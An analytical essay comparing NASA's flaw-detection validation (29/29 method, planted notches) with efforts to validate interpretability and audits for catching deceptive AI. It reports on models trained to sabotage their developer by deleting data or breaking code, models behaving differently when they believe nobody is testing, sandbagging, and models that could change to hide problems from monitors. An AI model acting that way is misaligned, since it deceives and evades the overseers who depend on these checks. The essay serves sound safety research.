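Aerospace engineers have based safety decisions on tests with planted flaws for about 50 years. They check parts for cracks without cutting them open, using ultrasound, dyes, X-rays or eddy currents (currents induced in the metal, which a crack disturbs). *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) describes NASA's rules. For fracture-critical metal parts of crewed spacecraft, an inspection must have at least a 90% chance of detecting a crack of a stated size, and the engineers must show this with 95% confidence.

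One accepted way to show this is to test the inspector on at least 29 specimens with deliberately made flaws of that size. Engineers call this the 29/29 method because the inspector has to find all of them. The number comes from the formula above. An inspector who detects exactly 90% of flaws has a 5.2% chance of finding all 28 flaws in a set of 28, which is slightly too high, and a 4.7% chance of finding all 29 in a set of 29.

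The rule rejects many good inspectors. Someone who detects 95% of flaws has only a 23% chance of passing. Engineers could allow one miss, but would then need 46 specimens for the same confidence.

The trial also has to include places without flaws, since an inspector who marked every place as flawed would detect every flaw. NASA's standard requires engineers to measure the false alarm rate but doesn't set a limit. Koshti and colleagues use a limit of 1% with 95% confidence in their examples. Their method needs fewer flawed specimens (they suggest at least ten) because it uses the strength of each signal, not just whether the inspector found the flaw. However, engineers have to assume that the signals follow a particular statistical distribution. Probes also give a continuous score, so researchers could use a similar method, but they would have to check the assumed distribution for each kind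 of behaviour.

NASA engineers assume that a part has a crack just too small to detect reliably, and calculate whether the part would survive it. They don't require inspectors to prove that the part has no cracks. According to the handbook on the website of AFGROW, a program for analysing crack growth, no practical flaw size is certain to be detected. Interpretability has no equivalent calculation, so nobody can say how weak a hidden behaviour has to be before it is safe to miss.

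Researchers could at least plant each behaviour at several strengths and plot how often a method finds it. But a single measure of strength may not be enough. *A Survey of NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022) reprints inspection results from the early 1970s. None of the 24 inspections found one crack that was 0.021 inches deep, but 21 of them found another that was equally deep and about four times as long.

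### Machined notches and natural cracks

The flaws in these trials are often notches that technicians cut with an electric discharge, because it is difficult to obtain enough real cracks of the right size. *Comparison of Signal Response Between EDM Notch and Cracks*, a NASA study, describes how inspectors calibrate an eddy-current instrument on a notch, then treat as a defect any signal more than half as strong as the notch's. A natural crack seldom gives the same signal as a notch of the same size, so an instrument that finds every notch might miss cracks.

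Engineers deal with this by recording the signals from different kinds of flaw, or from flaws in parts of different shapes, and working out a formula, called a transfer function, that converts one to the other. *An Eddy Current Case Study using NASA's Transfer Function* shows how this works for thin welded panels. The engineers first compared notches in the real component with notches in simple panels to find what size of panel flaw was equivalent to the critical flaw in the component. They then grew fatigue cracks of that size in panels and tested the inspection on those.

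Engineers can convert results from artificial cracks to natural ones because they can produce fairly realistic cracks by loading metal repeatedly. Interpretability researchers have no comparable way to convert results from planted behaviours to natural ones.

The engineers' standards weren't always rigorous either. For common inspection methods, NASA publishes standard flaw sizes that certified inspectors can use without running their own trial. Parker and colleagues found that some of these sizes came from a 1973 analysis that contained mathematical errors and overestimated how well inspections worked. Others came from undocumented judgement, and many had no traceable source. Even so, NASA has used the standard sizes in numerous programmes without a known failure attributable to them.

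That record is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that inspectors find 90% of such cracks. If dangerous cracks are rare, or if other safety margins usually prevent a failure, poor inspections could go unnoticed for a long time. A developer who has released several models without an incident should be similarly careful about crediting the method used to clear them for release.

NASA also treats whether an inspection works and whether it can be dropped as separate questions. According to OneStopNDT's *NESC Develops Probabilistic Method to Estimate Risk of Reducing NDE* (2026), the agency's engineering and safety centre has developed a way to estimate how much risk dropping an inspection would add and to check whether other measures could offset it.

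### An interpretability safety case

The most detailed proposal for relying on interpretability in this way is *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Grosse, 2024). A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The post describes three hypothetical safety cases for a model capable of sabotaging its developer's work. ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models with very dangerous capabilities. The post appeared on an Anthropic blog but was not company policy.

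One of the sketches relies on interpretability. The developer uses sparse autoencoders or a similar method to find features associated with deception and harmful plans, then monitors them while the model is in use. The developer also manipulates features to see whether the model behaves differently when it believes nobody is testing it. To validate the method, a red team trains models to misbehave and a second team tries to catch them. If the most serious features activate more than a handful of times in deployment, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one.

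These features are hard to find. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* points out that a feature for intending serious harm should almost never be active in normal use, but a sparse autoencoder generally learns only features that are active in its training data. Developers would have to find the feature elsewhere, such as in an earlier version of the model or in transcripts of harmful behaviour, and hope that it works the same way in the deployed model. Goldowsky-Dill thinks developers might gather enough evidence to consider this likely, but would struggle to be highly confident. Validation would require several realistic planted models, and he expects realistic models of scheming to be hard to make.

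A reply from the sketch's side agreed that this was an open problem. It suggested that a combination of features might work better than one, such as a feature for a harmful plan being active while a feature for fictional characters is not. This would help with false alarms, which are very serious under the rule for withdrawing a model. If a feature were wrongly active in one conversation out of a million, a model with ten million conversations a day would produce about ten false alarms daily.

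The argument from the planted models to the real one also has a gap. If a planted model stops sabotaging its developer when someone ablates a feature, the feature is probably necessary for sabotage in that model. But another model could plan sabotage using features nobody has identified. Grosse accepted that none of the three sketches fully succeeded.

### Whether anyone can test a deception detector

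The red team in that proposal must be able to plant the problem it is worried about. This may not yet be possible for deception, according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025). The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Testing a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and the label depends on what the model believes and wants.

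They compare this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may intend to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. It would help to see whether the dog changes its approach when the owner is obviously sceptical. Similarly, researchers can train a model to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice, but the model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. A deception detector could work perfectly on this model and fail on one that reasons about what its auditors will conclude.

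Many existing tests have two other ambiguities. If a prompt asks a model to play a dishonest character, the model's false statements may be fiction. A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe, so a statement that contradicts its usual answer may be sincere.

Smith and colleagues had hoped that planted-behaviour models would avoid these problems, but now doubt it. Training a model on examples of lying mainly teaches it what to say, and may give it only a reflex. Training it on documents can sometimes give it a false belief, but researchers still have to check that it holds the belief, and training it to conceal the belief removes the easiest way to check. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect other behaviour, such as a belief about the user's gender that changes the model's advice even though the model won't state the belief.

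Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can show that a detector works on strategic deception, and that developers need such evidence before taking a costly step such as pausing a deployment. They don't predict that detectors will fail. In the earlier calculation, finding 299 planted reflexes would bound the miss rate for reflexes but not for strategic deception.

This is a serious objection to relying on a clean result, but it matters less when an auditor uses a detector to find suspicious transcripts and then investigates them. Evaluators can also test for something easier to establish than an intention to deceive. In the sandbagging games, for example, a password showed whether a model could do better than it had, without anyone having to decide what the model believed. Smith and colleagues agree that such a concrete target is useful, though a method that meets it may still fail on strategic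 deception.

### Proving that something is absent

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people avoid using AI in many high-stakes settings because they can't fully set limits on its behaviour, and that seeing inside models could help. One argument for going further and relying on interpretability to find deception is that a deceptive model can give evaluators the answers they want, but faking its internal processing seems much harder.

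In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) says he used to accept this argument but now thinks interpretability also can't meet the standard applied to behavioural tests. Current tools make errors, and overlapping features are hard to separate. Researchers can find evidence for a particular mechanism, but to show that a model has no mechanism for deception, they would need to know they hadn't overlooked one. Even understanding 99.99% of the model might not be enough.

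One commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only the part they understood. Another replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50% of the small parts of a model that they try to explain. A reconstruction made with sparse autoencoders may also carry over computation that nobody understands.

Nanda suggests that a highly reliable safeguard might be one with a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Showing that a method misses no more than 0.1% of cases would require a perfect score on 2,995 independent cases, so tests on planted models are very unlikely to provide that much assurance for any method. This applies equally to behavioural and white-box tests, which supports Nanda's view that neither should be relied on alone. He recommends combining imperfect methods that make different errors, and still considers interpretability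 useful as one of them.

He is pessimistic about what human researchers are likely to achieve, but he says he can't predict what large numbers of advanced AI researchers might discover. That exception became more important in April 2026, when Anthropic reported that autonomous AI agents had outperformed human researchers on one open problem in alignment, how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

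Unlike a crack, a model might change in ways that hide a problem from the inspection method, especially if developers train the model on that method's output. The miss rate from earlier tests would then no longer apply. According to a summary of the paper, *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) guards against this by ruling out training objectives that use the features on which the safety case depends. Evaluators would also have to repeat their tests when models or training methods change substantially.

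### Circuits with provable guarantees

Some researchers want to replace part of this statistical evidence with proof. An ordinary faithfulness score comes from a sample of inputs, so a circuit might match the model on all of them and differ on an input nearby. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits that provably match the model over a whole region. If f_G is the full network and f_C is the circuit with everything else fixed, they require

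‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within a distance ε of x

where x is a chosen input, such as an image, and δ is the largest difference they will accept. To check this, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that feeds both the same input. A verifier, which is a program that calculates limits on a network's outputs, then determines whether the two outputs could ever differ by more than δ.

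A second guarantee covers ablation. It requires the circuit to match the model when the components outside the circuit are set to any values the network could produce on a given range of inputs, not just zeros, averages or a few samples. The result then depends less on which replacement values are chosen. Circuits that Hadad and colleagues found by ordinary sampling stopped being faithful after extremely small changes to the input.

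The proof concerns a circuit's outputs and doesn't show that the circuit is the only explanation. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It combines six components with XOR, and its output always equals x₂. The first component is x₂, so it matches the network by itself. The second and fourth components are x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂, and combining these also gives x₂. Both circuits match the network on every possible input, and removing any component from either would break the match, yet they share no components.

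The experiments so far cover standard vision models from verification research, not language models. The simplest search makes one verifier check for each component or connection it considers, so the 26,000 possible connections in Gemma 2 2B would require 26,000 checks. To guarantee that no remaining connection can be removed, the search may have to go through the list repeatedly, which could take hundreds of millions of checks. A faster search needs only about 15 checks, but it gives a much weaker guarantee that the circuit contains no unnecessary parts.

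Even at a larger scale, the guarantee would apply only to the regions researchers chose to check. A hidden behaviour with an unknown trigger could lie outside them. For now, these methods are most useful for making claims about small circuits more reliable, and they can't support a decision to release a language model.

### White-box evidence in release decisions

Risk assessments have relied on interpretability much less in practice than in the 2024 sketch. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on whether its models might sabotage the company or its customers, and described it as practice for the kind of safety argument its policy would eventually require. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) says the work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. The report examined nine ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe.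 *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk* notes that the report used no white-box methods.

White-box evidence cast doubt on Claude Sonnet 4.5's clean behavioural results during testing. This was a sensible use of the evidence because it made the developer more cautious. However, the experiment doesn't show how often the technique would miss a model that recognised tests in some other way.

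Later assessments state more explicitly how much weight they give each piece of evidence. *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), an outside review, reports that Anthropic considered eight routes to harm and estimated the strength of each factor that reduced the risk. Such estimates help readers see which parts of the argument matter most. To check an estimate that depends on a detection method, readers would also need to know how many cases were planted, how many the method missed and how many false alarms it raised.

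Developers have no agreed way to produce those figures. The *Singapore Consensus*, a 2025 statement of research priorities, lists safety cases as a use for interpretability, but describes methods that can scale and outperform black-box tools as a goal researchers are still working towards. By November 2026, Barez and colleagues still found that different methods used incompatible metrics. They consider it largely untested whether understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, and recommend interpretability as one layer of protection among several. After the sandbagging games, in which the UK AI Security Institute took part, Taylor and colleagues advised developers to train away possible sandbagging in the short term instead of relying on detection.

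One test provides some figures for a real pre-release audit, although the audit examined only behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, but not to hide the sabotage. A human auditor had two hours to identify the saboteurs among five models, using about 2,100 transcripts from an automated tester.

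The auditor correctly classified all five models, three saboteurs and two harmless ones. He was more than 97% confident that each saboteur was trying to harm the company, and put the chance below 50% for each harmless model. The automated tester's summary and average scores identified only one saboteur. The tester had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts from the other two, but combining thousands of results, many showing unrelated odd behaviour, obscured the evidence. The auditor found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

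These results are good evidence that the audit can catch open sabotage, but weak evidence about its error rates. Even if the three saboteurs were independent, the miss rate could be as high as 63%, and with only two harmless models, the false alarm rate could be as high as 78%. All five models also came from the same starting model, and the saboteurs had similar training. Treutlein and colleagues want to repeat the test with subtler sabotage, with models trained to conceal it, and with models that notice they are being tested. To meet NASA's standard for crack inspection in any one of these cases, the audit would have to catch 29 independent saboteurs without a miss.
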